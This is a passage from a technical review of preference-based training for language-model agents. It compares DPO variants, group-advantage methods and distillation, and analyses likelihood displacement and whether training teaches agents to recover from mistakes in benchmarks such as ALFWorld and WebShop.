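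The labels are easy to produce but somewhat crude, since a sensible call may be marked as worse only because ChatGPT made a mistake two steps later. Even so, the share of tasks that got a substantive answer, right or wrong, rose from 53% to 65% with Llama-2-7B and by 8 to 18 points with three other base models. ChatGPT preferred the agent's answers to its own reference solutions 65% of the time after preference training, compared with 61% after cloning alone.

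At test time, both agents could abandon a branch and go back. The trained agent needed 22.6 steps on average and the other needed 32.1, a difference Chen and colleagues attribute to fewer pointless branches. Avoiding these branches prevents mistakes rather than correcting them. The preferred step in every pair lies on the successful path, so the training never rewards the decision to abandon a bad branch.

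The same limit applies to Zhai and colleagues' pairs, which all start from points on a successful run. Agent Q's trainer instead compares actions at every page in the tree, including pages the agent reached by mistake, so its pairs can show which action recovers from the mistake. Putta and colleagues measured only Agent Q's overall success, so their results don't show whether it learned to recover.

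### Segments and groups of actions

Some behaviour makes sense only over several steps. Fetching an apple from the fridge means walking there, opening the door and taking the apple, and none of these steps is much use alone. *SDPO* (2025) therefore selects key segments of a conversation and applies DPO to them. Its social dialogue agents did better on the SOTOPIA benchmark than GPT-4o and agents trained with other forms of DPO.

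*Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) combines three sizes of comparison in a method called hierarchical preference learning (HPL). The first set of pairs compares whole runs. The second compares the rest of the expert's run from a given step with the agent's attempt to finish from there. The third compares groups of actions, which can be formed, for example, by having GPT-4o divide the expert's run into subtasks. For each subtask, the agent produces a sequence of the same length from the same starting point. Rollouts from the end of each sequence are used to estimate its value.

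HPL then orders the pairs of groups by difficulty. Training starts with pairs of short groups whose values differ widely, then adds longer groups and pairs with closer values, and finally uses all the pairs. HPL beat earlier methods on three agent benchmarks.

With the same number of rollouts, the value estimate for a group of actions is as noisy as the estimate for a single action. But a run contains fewer groups than steps, so a fixed budget allows more rollouts for each group. Two groups are also likely to differ more in value than two single actions, which makes them easier to rank.

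### Reweighting the steps: DMPO

Shi and colleagues' DMPO keeps the whole-run pairs and changes the objective. Ordinary DPO penalises the agent for choosing differently from the reference model in a given state. DMPO instead penalises it for ending up in different states and actions overall. The quantity it uses is the occupancy measure d(s, a), the share of its time that an agent spends taking action a in state s, with a step at time t discounted by γᵗ. The new goal is to maximise

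E[r(s, a)] − β KL(d ‖ d₀)

where d₀ is the reference model's occupancy. As with DPO, the best solution has a simple form:

d\*(s, a) = d₀(s, a) exp(r(s, a)/β) / Z

Z sums over all state-action pairs, so it is the same constant for every state. Solving for the reward gives r(s, a) = β log[d\*(s, a) / d₀(s, a)] + β log Z.

The sum of discounted rewards over a run of T steps includes β log Z multiplied by (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ). This factor depends on T, so the β log Z terms don't cancel when one run's total is subtracted from that of a run of a different length. DMPO's length normalisation divides each run's total by its own factor, which leaves a single β log Z in each, and these cancel.

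The chance of reaching a state depends on all the actions before it, so early actions enter the sum many times. After simplification, the loss is DPO's with a weight on each action:

φ(t, T) = γᵗ (1 − γᵀ⁻ᵗ) / (1 − γᵀ)

With 15 steps and γ = 0.9, the first action has a weight of 1, the tenth 0.23 and the last 0.03. DMPO needs no extra data or rollouts, but it assigns credit by position alone. That helps if late steps are mostly noise, as in the failed runs full of repeated actions where DMPO did well. This weighting should hurt if the step that causes the failure comes last, like the hasty "buy now" in the hair-treatment run.

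Shi and colleagues motivate the occupancy constraint partly as a way to help agents recover from mistakes. In imitation learning, an agent that must match the expert's occupancy has a reason to return to the expert's path after straying. This argument doesn't carry over well to DMPO, which ties the agent to the reference model's occupancy, not the expert's, and whose final loss contains only actions from the two runs in the pair. If neither run shows a return to the right path, weighting their actions differently can't add one. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that the derivation is approximate, because a language agent's state includes its whole history and the agent can't reach some occupancies as a result.

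### Keeping several successful routes: DDO

DPO has no way to treat two actions as equally good. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that DPO therefore tends to push an agent towards one route even when several work, leaving the agent without a fallback if that route is blocked. The paper's method, DDO, uses a new loss and a procedure for collecting branches.

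Data collection starts from a successful run. The trainer restores up to five points along it and, at each, asks a large expert model for up to three different actions. The expert continues the run from each action to the end, and the trainer records success or failure. Each restored point then has a set of actions with known outcomes, often including several successes.

DDO's loss is ordinary DPO for a success and a failure from the same point, but for two successes it sets a finite target for their relative probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives two successful actions relative probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. DDO raises each to the power α, which is 0.5 by default, and rescales them to sum to 1, giving 0.67 and 0.33. The first action's advantage falls from four times as likely to twice as likely. The loss is smallest at this new ratio and rises if the agent favors the first action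 more or less than that. With α = 1 the target would keep the original ratio, and with α = 0 it would make the two actions equally likely.

This pull is weak at the start of training. With β = 0.1, a pair of successes like the one above produces a gradient on the margin about a thirtieth as large as that from a success–failure pair. The pull matters more when the agent begins to drift towards one route, because it slows that drift.

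Ko and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, with a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model as the expert. They tested it on WebShop, BabyAI (navigation in a grid) and BabaIsAI (puzzles in which the player can change the rules). On average across the three, the success rate was 66% for the cloned agent, 68% for the DPO agent and 76% for the DDO agent. DPO lowered the number of distinct successful routes per attempt from 0.36 to 0.31, while DDO raised it to 0.40. A higher sampling temperature gave the DPO agent nearly as many routes as DDO (0.39), but its success rate was still only 67%.

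A further experiment separates the effect of the data from that of the loss. Instead of branching, the trainer sampled full runs independently and paired them where they first diverged. This put 79% of the comparisons in the first fifth of the run, whereas branching put 56% in the second half. The table averages results from BabyAI and BabaIsAI, where the cloned agent started at 86%.

| | DPO loss | DDO loss |
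|---|---|---|
| Pairs from independent runs | 77% | 85% |
| Pairs from branching | 89% | 95.5% |

Branching adds 10.5 to 12 points, and the choice of loss adds 6.5 to 8. DPO trained only on early pairs left the agent performing worse than it had after cloning. The position of the comparisons in the run therefore matters more here than how the loss treats ties. Branching also needed only 44% as many requests to the expert as independent sampling for each distinct successful route.

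The expert finishes each branch, so an action is labeled successful if a 122-billion-parameter model can still complete the task after it, even if the small agent could not. This weakness in the labels may explain why cloning the successful branches made the agent worse in the control experiment. Success on BabyAI and BabaIsAI fell from 86% to between 64% and 72% with cloning, while it rose to 96% with DDO. Ko and colleagues stress the gap of 24 to 32 points, but only 10 of those points are DDO's gain over the starting point, and the rest is the loss from cloning.

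Ko and colleagues also tested directly whether DDO helps agents recover. They took successful BabyAI runs, replaced one action with a different valid one, and let the agent continue. The DDO agent still succeeded 75.2% of the time and the DPO agent 69.7%. With at most 120 edited runs per method, this gap could easily be chance. The replacement was also an arbitrary action rather than a mistake the agent was inclined to make. If it was a turn in the wrong direction, for example, the agent may only have needed to turn back.

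### Learning from failures without pairs

Pairing wastes data when an agent succeeds twice and fails six times at the same task. Zhou, Li and Zeng (2026), in *Token-level Advantage Policy Optimization from Negative Feedback in Multi-Turn Agents*, use all eight runs. Their method, TAPO, gives each run an advantage:

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

With two successes out of eight, each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. With six successes, each success gets about +0.58 and each failure about −1.73, so a failure counts for more when failures are rare. Training raises the probability of tokens in runs with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others. It stops adjusting a token's probability once that probability has changed by a set ratio. The trainer discards any group with no successes. A smaller second term in the objective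 trains the agent to imitate the successful runs.

Every token in a run gets the same advantage, so training also penalizes the good actions in a failed run. TAPO reduces this problem by skipping the half of all tokens that the model is most certain about, on the theory that real decisions happen where it is uncertain. This filter added 3.4 points on average. But an uncertain action isn't necessarily wrong, and the filter can skip wrong actions that the model was confident about.

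One simpler scheme, NSR, gives every success +1 and every failure −1. With Qwen3-4B, NSR averaged 85.6 across WebShop, ScienceWorld and ALFWorld, compared with 89.4 for TAPO, 84.4 for cloning the agent's own successes and 80.2 for DPO on pairs. A trainer could also label each run in the prompt as a success or a failure, clone both kinds, and ask for a success at test time. Another option is to clone only the useful opening of an expert's failed run, but that raises the credit assignment problem again, because someone has to decide where the useful part ends.

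### How much comes from the contrast

Several of these studies include an agent trained only on successful runs, so we can estimate how much the failures add. The last column below gives the share of the total gain that came from training on successes alone.

| Study and test | Before | Successes only | With failures | Share from successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putta and colleagues, OpenTable | 18.6 | 67.2 | 71.8 | 91% |
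| Zhou and colleagues, three benchmarks | 70.3 | 81.7 | 87.0 | 68% |
| Zhai and colleagues, WebShop | 30 | 44 | 53 | 61% |
| Zhai and colleagues, HotpotQA | 20 | 23 | 27 | 43% |
| Putta and colleagues, WebShop | 28.6 | 31.3 | 40.6 | 23% |
| Song and colleagues, ScienceWorld unseen | 53.0 | 54.3 | 65.0 | 11% |

Every row shows training on failures with whole-run DPO, except Zhou and colleagues', which shows TAPO. Putta and colleagues also report a WebShop result of 37.5% after DPO, which would raise the share of the gain from successes to 30%.

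The gains from successful examples alone vary widely, and much of the variation follows how the agent had been trained beforehand. The OpenTable agent and Zhai and colleagues' agents had no training on the task, so they improved a lot from good examples alone. The agents in the last two rows had already cloned successful runs in the same environment, and more successes added little. Zhou and colleagues' agent is the exception, because it had also cloned expert runs but still gained 11 points from its own successes.

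Even within that study, how much failures help depends on the task. On WebShop, Zhou and colleagues got 82.1 from successes alone and 81.9 with failures added. On unseen ALFWorld tasks, adding failures accounted for about half of a 22-point gain. The headline scores were taken after three passes through the data for WebShop and ScienceWorld but after five for ALFWorld. With the best single stopping point, the average falls from 87.0 to 86.0 and the contribution of failures from 5.3 points to 4.3.

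### Offline preferences against online reinforcement learning

Most of the methods above collect all their runs before training. In *STAPO*, Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026) call online reinforcement learning the dominant way to train agents on long tasks, but their comparison includes no offline preference method, and Zhou and colleagues' comparison includes no online method. The two papers also use different models and starting points, so their scores can't be compared directly.

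| Method | Model | ALFWorld success | WebShop average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs | Qwen3-4B | 85.5 seen, 81.3 unseen | 74.3 |
| TAPO | Qwen3-4B | 95.6 seen, 94.6 unseen | 81.9 |
| GRPO (online) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72.8 | 75.8 |
| GiGPO (online) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 86.7 | 83.1 |
| STAPO (online) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 92.2 | 85.9 |
| GRPO (online) | Qwen2.5-7B | 77.6 | 79.3 |
| GiGPO (online) | Qwen2.5-7B | 90.8 | 84.4 |
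| STAPO (online) | Qwen2.5-7B | 96.9 | 89.1 |

DPO on pairs performs about as well as GRPO, the simplest of these online methods, and worse than the stronger ones, even when those use a smaller model. TAPO, which uses GRPO's group advantage but samples from a fixed reference agent, nearly matches the stronger online methods on ALFWorld. These results suggest that online training can reach higher performance, though a fair ranking would need the same model, expert runs and number of attempts.

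In online training, an agent that never earns a reward has nothing to learn from, a problem that expert runs avoid. This happened when Qi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on WebShop with GiGPO, and the agent's success rate stayed at zero. It began to improve with STAPO, which adds a reward for paying attention to the goal and the history.

Comparing GRPO with GiGPO helps show the effect of credit assignment, because the model stays the same. GRPO judges an action only by the final result of its run. GiGPO also finds states that several runs reached and compares what the agent did next in each run. This added 13 to 14 points on ALFWorld and 5 to 7 on WebShop. The agent reached these states by itself, so they include states that resulted from its mistakes. For example, if an agent that should fetch an egg picks up a tomato in three of its eight runs, GiGPO can compare what followed in those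 three, and putting the tomato back earns credit if it led to the egg.

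## What the training does to the probabilities of actions

DPO uses the same kind of update whether a pair consists of whole runs, single actions or branches. It pushes the preferred item's probability up and the other's down. Because an agent's probabilities add up to 1, the update also changes the probabilities of actions that appear in neither item, and one of those may be the action that repairs a mistake.

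### The gradient

For one pair, Rafailov and colleagues give the gradient of the loss as

∇L = −β σ(−M) [∇ log π(e⁺ | u) − ∇ log π(e⁻ | u)]

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the model's weights. Training takes small steps against this gradient, so it pushes the preferred run e⁺ up and the rejected run e⁻ down.

The weight σ(−M) is the probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to the wrong ranking, and it shrinks as the margin grows. It multiplies both pushes equally. Since it depends only on the margin, it does not strengthen the upward push when the preferred run loses probability, unless the margin also shrinks.

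Training applies a separate push, up or down, to the probability of each action in a run. To choose among options, a model gives each one a score, called a logit, then converts the logits to probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If training could adjust every logit independently, an upward push on an option with probability p would raise its logit in proportion to 1 − p and lower each other option's logit in proportion to that other option's probability. A downward push would lower the option's logit and raise the others, with the largest increases going to the options that were already most likely. In a real network the options share weights, which adds further effects.

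### Two outcomes with the same loss

Take the earlier worked pair again, with β = 0.1, but suppose that both runs become less likely.

| | Reference model | Earlier outcome | Both runs fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good run | −40 | −38 | −44 |
| Bad run | −35 | −45 | −51 |
| Margin | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.263 | 0.263 |
| Good run's probability, relative to the reference model | 1 | 7.4 | 0.018 |

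The margin in the last column is 0.1 × (−4 − (−16)) = 1.2, so the loss is the same for both outcomes, even though the good run becomes seven times as likely as before training in one and about 1/55 as likely in the other.

The last column is the earlier outcome with both probabilities multiplied by e⁻⁶, or about 1/400. More generally, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that multiplying the probabilities of all recorded responses to a prompt by a common factor leaves the loss unchanged, and that the loss does not constrain which unrecorded responses receive the remaining probability.

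The fall in the good run's probability is called likelihood displacement. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. For an agent, it would be benign if the probability shifted to another way of completing the task, or to the same decisions with differently worded reasoning. Razin and colleagues point out that few answers are correct in mathematics, so almost any displacement does harm. The same presumably applies at a step where only one command will work.

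### Why the preferred item can become less likely

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, propose that the downward push is responsible. They prove, for a simple classifier, that lowering the probability of one option always raises that of the most likely remaining option. They call this the squeezing effect because unlikely options also tend to lose probability to the most likely one. The effect is strongest when the rejected option was already unlikely, because that option has little probability to give up and most of the gain comes from the other options.

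To look for the effect in language models, Ren and Sutherland trained models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on two sets of chat preferences. None of the responses they tracked became more likely during DPO, including rephrasings of the preferred response. They also measured the model's most likely next token at each point in the preferred response. The log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability on the top choices could explain why some models start repeating phrases after preference training.

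Squeezing should be milder at the start of ETO than in training on other models' responses, because ETO's rejected runs come from the agent itself and consist mostly of actions it was likely to take. But training repeats the same runs three times, and by the later passes many of those actions may have become unlikely.

Razin and colleagues object that this account leaves out the upward push. In Ren and Sutherland's own simplified setting, the two pushes together raise the preferred logit, lower the rejected one by the same amount, and leave the others alone. The preferred option's log-probability then changes in proportion to

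1 − p⁺ + p⁻

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the current probabilities of the preferred and rejected options. This is never negative, so the preferred option cannot fall. Ren and Sutherland accept that the effect becomes more complicated when both pushes act on sequences of tokens. Squeezing can therefore help explain where lost probability goes, but it doesn't by itself explain why the preferred response loses any.

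The explanation that Razin and colleagues offer is similarity inside the network. Before choosing each token, the model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden embedding. If two responses have similar embeddings, pushing one down tends to pull the other down too. Let H⁺ and H⁻ be the sums of the embeddings along the preferred and rejected responses. Their similarity score, called CHES, is

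H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

and a higher score predicts more displacement.

In their simplest test, Razin and colleagues trained three models on a single prompt with one-token answers. At some point in training, the probability of the preferred answer fell by 0.21 to 0.96. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers that became more likely. Displacement can therefore occur without long responses or large datasets, which other researchers had blamed for it. It also occurred in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one example, which makes limited model capacity an unlikely cause, and in models that skipped the cloning that usually precedes DPO, another proposed cause.

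Razin and colleagues then sorted real preference data by CHES and trained on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the losses. This is the strongest evidence for any of the explanations, because the score identifies the harmful pairs before training.

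When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct solely to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals, so lowering the probability of the rejected one made refusing in general less likely.

Agent runs could be especially prone to this problem because two attempts at the same task share the instruction, the format and often many observations, so their embeddings may be similar. In the chat data, pairs with a longer rejected response also tended to have higher CHES scores. This may be partly why Shi and colleagues got worse agents when the failed runs were longer.

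Other explanations concern the loss and the interaction between pairs. DPO's derivation starts with a penalty for moving away from the reference model on any possible response. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove that the same loss follows from a penalty that covers only the recorded responses. Under this weaker penalty, the best policy gives every recorded response, preferred or not, at most 1/e (about 37%) of its probability under the reference model, if some unrecorded response earns at least as much reward.

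Kim and colleagues observed the interaction between pairs directly. One training step on a single pair raised the probability of the preferred response and lowered that of the rejected one, but one step on a whole dataset lowered the probability of many preferred responses. They attribute this partly to responses with related meanings, since changing the probability of one also changes the probabilities of the others.

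### Attempts to prevent it

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, reduce the reward for pushing down the rejected response. If Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ are the two changes in log-probability, the margin becomes

M = β(Δ⁺ − fΔ⁻)

with f between 0 and 1. In the worked pair, f = 0.5 gives a margin of 0.7 when the good run rises and 0.4 when both runs fall, so the loss now favours the better outcome. With f = 0.95 the margins are 1.15 and 1.12, and the preference is very slight.

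Yang and colleagues also prove a trade-off. When raising the probability of one response in a pair tends to raise the other's as well, a single DPO-Shift step leaves the preferred response more likely than a DPO step would, but usually with a smaller margin between the two. Of the pairs they checked, 71.4% met this condition.

With f = 0.95, Llama-3-8B had a perplexity of 4.5 on the preferred responses in held-out data, compared with 19.0 after DPO. These correspond to geometric mean probabilities per token of about 0.22 and 0.05. But its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, was 6.44, slightly below DPO's 6.51, so keeping the preferred responses likely doesn't guarantee a better model. The score was 6.74 with f = 0.9 and 6.12 with f = 0.5. When Yang and colleagues tried f = 1.05, the model soon produced unreadable text.

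A common alternative adds a cloning term to the loss, which keeps raising the probability of the preferred response. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), the implicit reward, a measure of how far a response's probability has moved from its value under the reference model, stayed between −0.07 and +0.05 for preferred responses but fell to −14.2 for rejected ones. Nearly all the margin therefore came from making rejected responses less likely. A cloning term helps keep the actions in the preferred run probable, but it doesn't directly raise the probability of any action at states that appear only in the rejected run.

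In the refusal experiment, a cloning term prevented the drop in refusals, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusals further. For agents, however, such a filter might discard the most useful pairs, such as two runs that differ in a single decision.

Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to train the model to imitate both responses before DPO, so that the rejected one is no longer unlikely when DPO starts lowering its probability. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the ordinary model 69% of the time, and Claude preferred them 60% of the time. An agent trained this way would first learn to imitate its failed runs, which doesn't seem worthwhile when those actions are already likely.

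Pipano and colleagues change the penalty so that it no longer favours lowering the probabilities of the recorded responses. Their loss, SquaredPO, divides each change in log-probability by the ratio of the response's current probability to its reference probability. With β = 0.1, a fall of 4 in the bad run's log-probability contributes about 22 to the margin, compared with 0.4 under DPO. Training on that pair would almost stop long before the bad run's log-probability had fallen by 16. On a summarising task, SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

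Easy pairs can also cause squeezing. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that read images and text, traces the effect to rejected responses that the model already ranks far below the preferred ones. The weight σ(−M) reduces the push on these responses, but often not enough. A failed run full of nonsense could form such a pair with a successful run. The concern also applies to online training, since *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO and derives a score for identifying harmful tokens before an update.

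Improving the preferred responses has had modest benefits. Kim and colleagues sampled several answers from the model and replaced the original preferred response with the one a reward model rated best. The resulting model won 52.7% of comparisons against one trained on the original data. After a second round it won 58.6%, though it had also received more training by then.

### A state with three actions

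In the earlier example, the household agent should fetch an egg but has picked up a tomato. For illustration, we can give it three options with invented probabilities: put the tomato in the microwave, a further mistake (0.90); examine the tomato again, a useless repeat (0.09); or put the tomato back, which is the repair (0.01).

Even if training removed the mistake completely and the other two actions kept their proportions, the agent would choose the repair with a probability of only 0.01/0.10 = 0.10 and would examine the tomato the other nine times out of ten.

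Gradient training changes the ratios between the other actions' probabilities. Pushing down the mistake's probability raises the logit of each other action in proportion to that action's probability, so the logit of the repeat initially rises nine times as fast as the logit of the repair. The lower rows of the table show this process, assuming that training can adjust each logit separately and pushes only on the mistake.

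| | Mistake | Useless repeat | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Mistake removed, others rescaled | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Mistake pushed down to 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.481 | 0.019 |
| Mistake pushed down to 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.888 | 0.012 |
| Mistake pushed down to 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.986 | 0.004 |

The probability of the repair nearly doubles at first and then declines. By the time the agent has almost stopped making the mistake of microwaving the tomato, it is less likely to make the repair than it was before training, and it is still holding the tomato.

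### The coverage argument

This example suggests that, in general, comparing clean successes with failures may not teach recovery, because the preferred runs don't cover the situations in which the agent needs to recover.

| Step of the argument | Basis |
|---|---|
| If every preferred run is clean, states after a mistake occur only in rejected runs. | Derived, from the definition of a clean run |
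| At those states, every action in the data gets a direct downward push, even a sensible attempt at repair. | Derived, from the gradient |
| The lost probability goes mainly to other actions that the agent already finds likely. | Derived for a simple classifier; measured in chat models |
| An unlikely repair therefore stays unlikely. | A prediction, which assumes little helpful generalisation from other states |

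Kim and colleagues' analysis supports the view that training makes attempted repairs less likely. They show that, if responses don't influence one another, a training step raises a response's probability when its recorded win rate is higher than the current model implies, and lowers it when the rate is lower. A run that appears only as the rejected one has a recorded win rate of zero, so each step lowers its probability. This applies to the earlier run in which the agent put the tomato back but ran out of time.

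Training does not necessarily suppress repair on average. Suppose many rejected runs pass through the tomato state, and the agent sampled the next action in each from its own probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Each time training lowers the probability of one action, it raises the logits of the other two. At the start of training, when all pairs have equal weight, the increases and decreases cancel, so the average change in every logit is zero.

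The balance changes if putting the tomato back leads to full success. Such runs score the same as the expert's, so ETO drops them, and the rejected runs then contain only mistakes and repeats. Training against those actions favours the repair, but at first it raises the repair's logit only about a hundredth as much as training directly towards the repair would. The coverage argument is therefore more convincing as a claim that clean pairs barely teach repair than as a claim that training on them removes it.

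### Where the argument fails

Some preferred runs contain repairs. ETO selected GPT-4's WebShop runs by their scores, so they may include some in which GPT-4 opened the wrong product and went back. Any of the agent's own runs that outscored the expert's may also include repairs. In these cases, the loss directly raises the probability of the repair, but it also raises the probability of the mistake before it, because it does so for every action in the preferred run that the other run does not share.

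Pairs that branch after the mistake avoid this problem, because both actions follow the same history, including the mistake. Suppose that in a pair at the tomato state, putting the tomato back is the preferred action and microwaving it is the rejected one. With β = 0.1 and separately adjustable logits, a margin of 1.2 raises the logit for putting it back by 6 and lowers the logit for microwaving it by 6. The probability of putting it back is then about 0.98, compared with 0.02 for the useless repeat and less than 0.001 for microwaving. The margin is the same as in the worked pair of whole runs, but here the training teaches the repair directly. Putta and colleagues' search trees can supply such pairs.

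Generalisation is the hardest exception to assess, because a network doesn't learn about each state separately. In Kim and colleagues' test with a single pair, a response similar in meaning to the preferred one also became more likely. Similarly, clean runs that look for the egg in the fridge could make an agent more likely to look there after it has put the tomato down. Downward pushes may generalise too. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the effects of the two pushes and finds that, late in training, the downward one affects behaviour outside the training distribution. The paper suggests this may partly explain why DPO does better than cloning on new tasks.

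Generalisation can also make the mistake more likely. In a clean run, the agent picks up the egg and takes it to the microwave. The history is almost the same when it has picked up a tomato instead, so learning from the clean run could also make it more likely to take the tomato to the microwave. Ren and Sutherland measured a similar effect during cloning: training on the preferred answer to one question made that answer more likely for a different question. The agent never puts a wrong object back in clean runs, so it has less to generalise from when learning that repair. We can't tell from theory alone which influence is stronger, so the repair's probability has to be measured at such states before and after training.

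## Avoiding a mistake and recovering from one, measured separately

A replay test lets an agent continue from just after a known mistake, so it shows directly whether training has made repair more likely. Write h₁, …, h_N for the restored histories, each ending in a mistake. The recovery rate of an agent π is then

ρ(π) = [P(success | π, h₁) + … + P(success | π, h_N)] / N

where several continuations from each history supply the estimates. Avoiding mistakes in general cannot raise this number, because the household agent that should fetch an egg starts the test with the tomato already in its hand.

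Experimenters usually restore a state by repeating the recorded actions in a fresh copy of the environment. This works well in ALFWorld, where He and colleagues reproduced the recorded outcome of all 420 runs they replayed. Replay is less reliable on real interfaces. *AndroidFlux* (2026), a recovery test for phone agents, includes 80 human-checked cases. In 15 of them, repeating the actions did not reproduce the error, so the researchers rebuilt the state by hand and saved a snapshot. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), which tests computer-use agents, reports that replays can drift from the recording because of screen timing. The researchers tried each replay up to three times and excluded the cases that still failed.

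A higher recovery rate can also reflect greater general skill, since an agent that has become better at household tasks will succeed more often from any state. A useful control is to correct the mistake and let the same agent continue. The difference between its success rates from the corrected and mistaken states is how much the mistake lowers its chance of success.

### What a mistake costs in ALFWorld

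He et al. ran three Qwen3 models, with 8 to 235 billion parameters, on 140 held-out ALFWorld tasks. ALFWorld comes with a solver that has access to the full state of the house and can compute L(s), the smallest number of turns needed to finish the task from state s. A "pivotal mistake" is an action that increases L or makes the task impossible. Of the 262 failed runs, 155 contained at least one pivotal mistake. In the other 107, the model never moved further from the goal but still ran out of turns.

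The first pivotal mistake came at a median of turn 8 to 12 out of 30, depending on the model. The agents then used another 18 to 21 turns on average without recovering. They could see at most the last five turns, so forgetting may explain some of these wasted turns.

For the 72 failed runs of Qwen3-8B that contained a pivotal mistake, the researchers replayed the rest of the run with different changes.

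| Change to the run | Success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | 3.8–13.0 |
| Model chooses again at the pivotal turn | 6.9% | 2.4–12.2 |
| Solver's action at one later turn (51 runs) | 17.2% | 8.3–27.5 |
| Solver's action at the pivotal turn | 59.0% | 48.3–69.8 |
| Mistake kept, solver's action on the next two turns | 58.3% | 47.6–69.1 |
| Mistake kept, solver's action on the next three turns | 62.2% | 51.4–72.9 |

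Letting the model choose again made no difference because it nearly always repeated the mistake, which had a median probability of 0.999. Correcting the mistake raised success by about 51 points, and leaving it in place but guiding the next two turns worked equally well.

The match between 59% and 58% shows that most of these mistakes were easy to undo, but not that the model could undo them on its own. Without help, it recovered only 8% of the time. The solver supplied two actions after the mistake, compared with one at the pivotal turn. In the egg task, those two actions could put down the tomato and pick up the egg, leaving the agent about where a single correction would have. Household mistakes are also unusually easy to reverse, unlike a payment to the wrong person.

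### Removing a mistake without learning the right action

The same researchers then trained Qwen3-8B with on-policy distillation (OPD). In this method, a student model attempts the tasks itself, and a teacher scores every token the student writes. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Here the teacher was a copy of the student with extra guidance in its prompt. The table shows the results on the 140 held-out tasks after 120 training steps. The task counts are calculated from the reported percentages.

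| | Before OPD | After OPD |
|---|---|---|
| All failures | 79% (111 tasks) | 56% (78 tasks) |
| Failures with a pivotal mistake | 51% (72 tasks) | 49% (69 tasks) |
| Failures without one | 28% (39 tasks) | 6% (9 tasks) |

The agent failed 33 fewer tasks after training, and runs without a pivotal mistake accounted for 30 of that drop. The agent had become better at finishing tasks when it was already on course. It again failed about 70% of the 72 tasks that it had originally failed after a pivotal mistake, and it repeated the same kind of mistake in about half of the 72.

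Yet training had made the agent very unlikely to repeat its original mistakes. At the recorded pivotal turns, the median probability of the mistaken action fell from 0.999 to below 0.00001. The probability of the solver's action rose by ten orders of magnitude at the median but stayed below 0.01 at every one of them. At a typical pivotal turn, about 99% of the probability must therefore have gone to other actions. Some of these may have been as good as the solver's, since a task can have several shortest solutions, but the failure count suggests that most were not.

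The coverage argument predicts this pattern for repairs, but here it appears one step earlier, at the turn where the agent makes the mistake. It also slows further learning from the agent's own attempts. If the right action has a probability below 0.01 at that turn, the chance that at least one of eight attempts includes it is below 8%.

### Training prevention and recovery separately

PivotOPD, proposed by He and colleagues, adds two kinds of distillation to online reinforcement learning. A teacher model, usually larger than the student, reads each finished run along with its outcome, flags a few turns where the student may have gone wrong, and suggests a better action for each. If the student did something else, the trainer treats that turn as pivotal. In 77.8% of failed ALFWorld runs with a pivotal mistake, the teacher flagged at least one turn within one turn of the first such mistake,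 without access to the solver's answers. Random selection would have done so in about 31%.

Preventive distillation trains the student on the turn where it made the mistake. The trainer gives a frozen copy of the student a hint that names the better action, such as taking the egg, and compares the probability the copy assigns to each token of the student's recorded response with and without the hint. Training then raises the student's probability of the tokens that the hint made more likely and lowers its probability of the others.

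Recovery distillation starts after the mistake. The teacher gives the next useful action, such as putting back a tomato the agent picked up by mistake. The frozen copy receives this action as a hint and writes the reasoning and the command in its own words. The trainer discards any response that mentions the hint, then trains the student to produce the remaining responses without seeing the hint. The trainer does this for two turns after each mistake in ALFWorld and for one turn in WebShop.

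The reason for having the hinted copy write the response is that the student almost never produces the repair itself. Let p be the student's probability of the repair and q the hinted copy's. If training samples actions from the student and weights each by some signal w, the expected push on the repair's logit is

p (w − w̄)

where w is the signal for the repair and w̄ is the student's average signal. However good the repair is, the push vanishes as p approaches zero. Recovery distillation samples from the hinted copy instead. Its push is at least

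δ (q − p)

provided that the hint makes the repair at least e^δ times as likely. The number δ, set to 5, caps the signal.

Suppose p is 0.001 and q is 0.8, with all other actions grouped into one. Preventive distillation applied at this state would give a push of about 0.008, whereas recovery distillation gives about 4, before the trainer weights the two terms.

To test recovery, the researchers had each trained version continue eight times from each of the 72 mistakes the untrained Qwen3-8B had made. The solver had identified these mistakes, so the test did not reward agreement with the teacher. The last two columns count the mistakes from which an agent recovered more often and less often, respectively, than the untrained model did.

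| Agent | Recovery rate | More often | Less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.3% | – | – |
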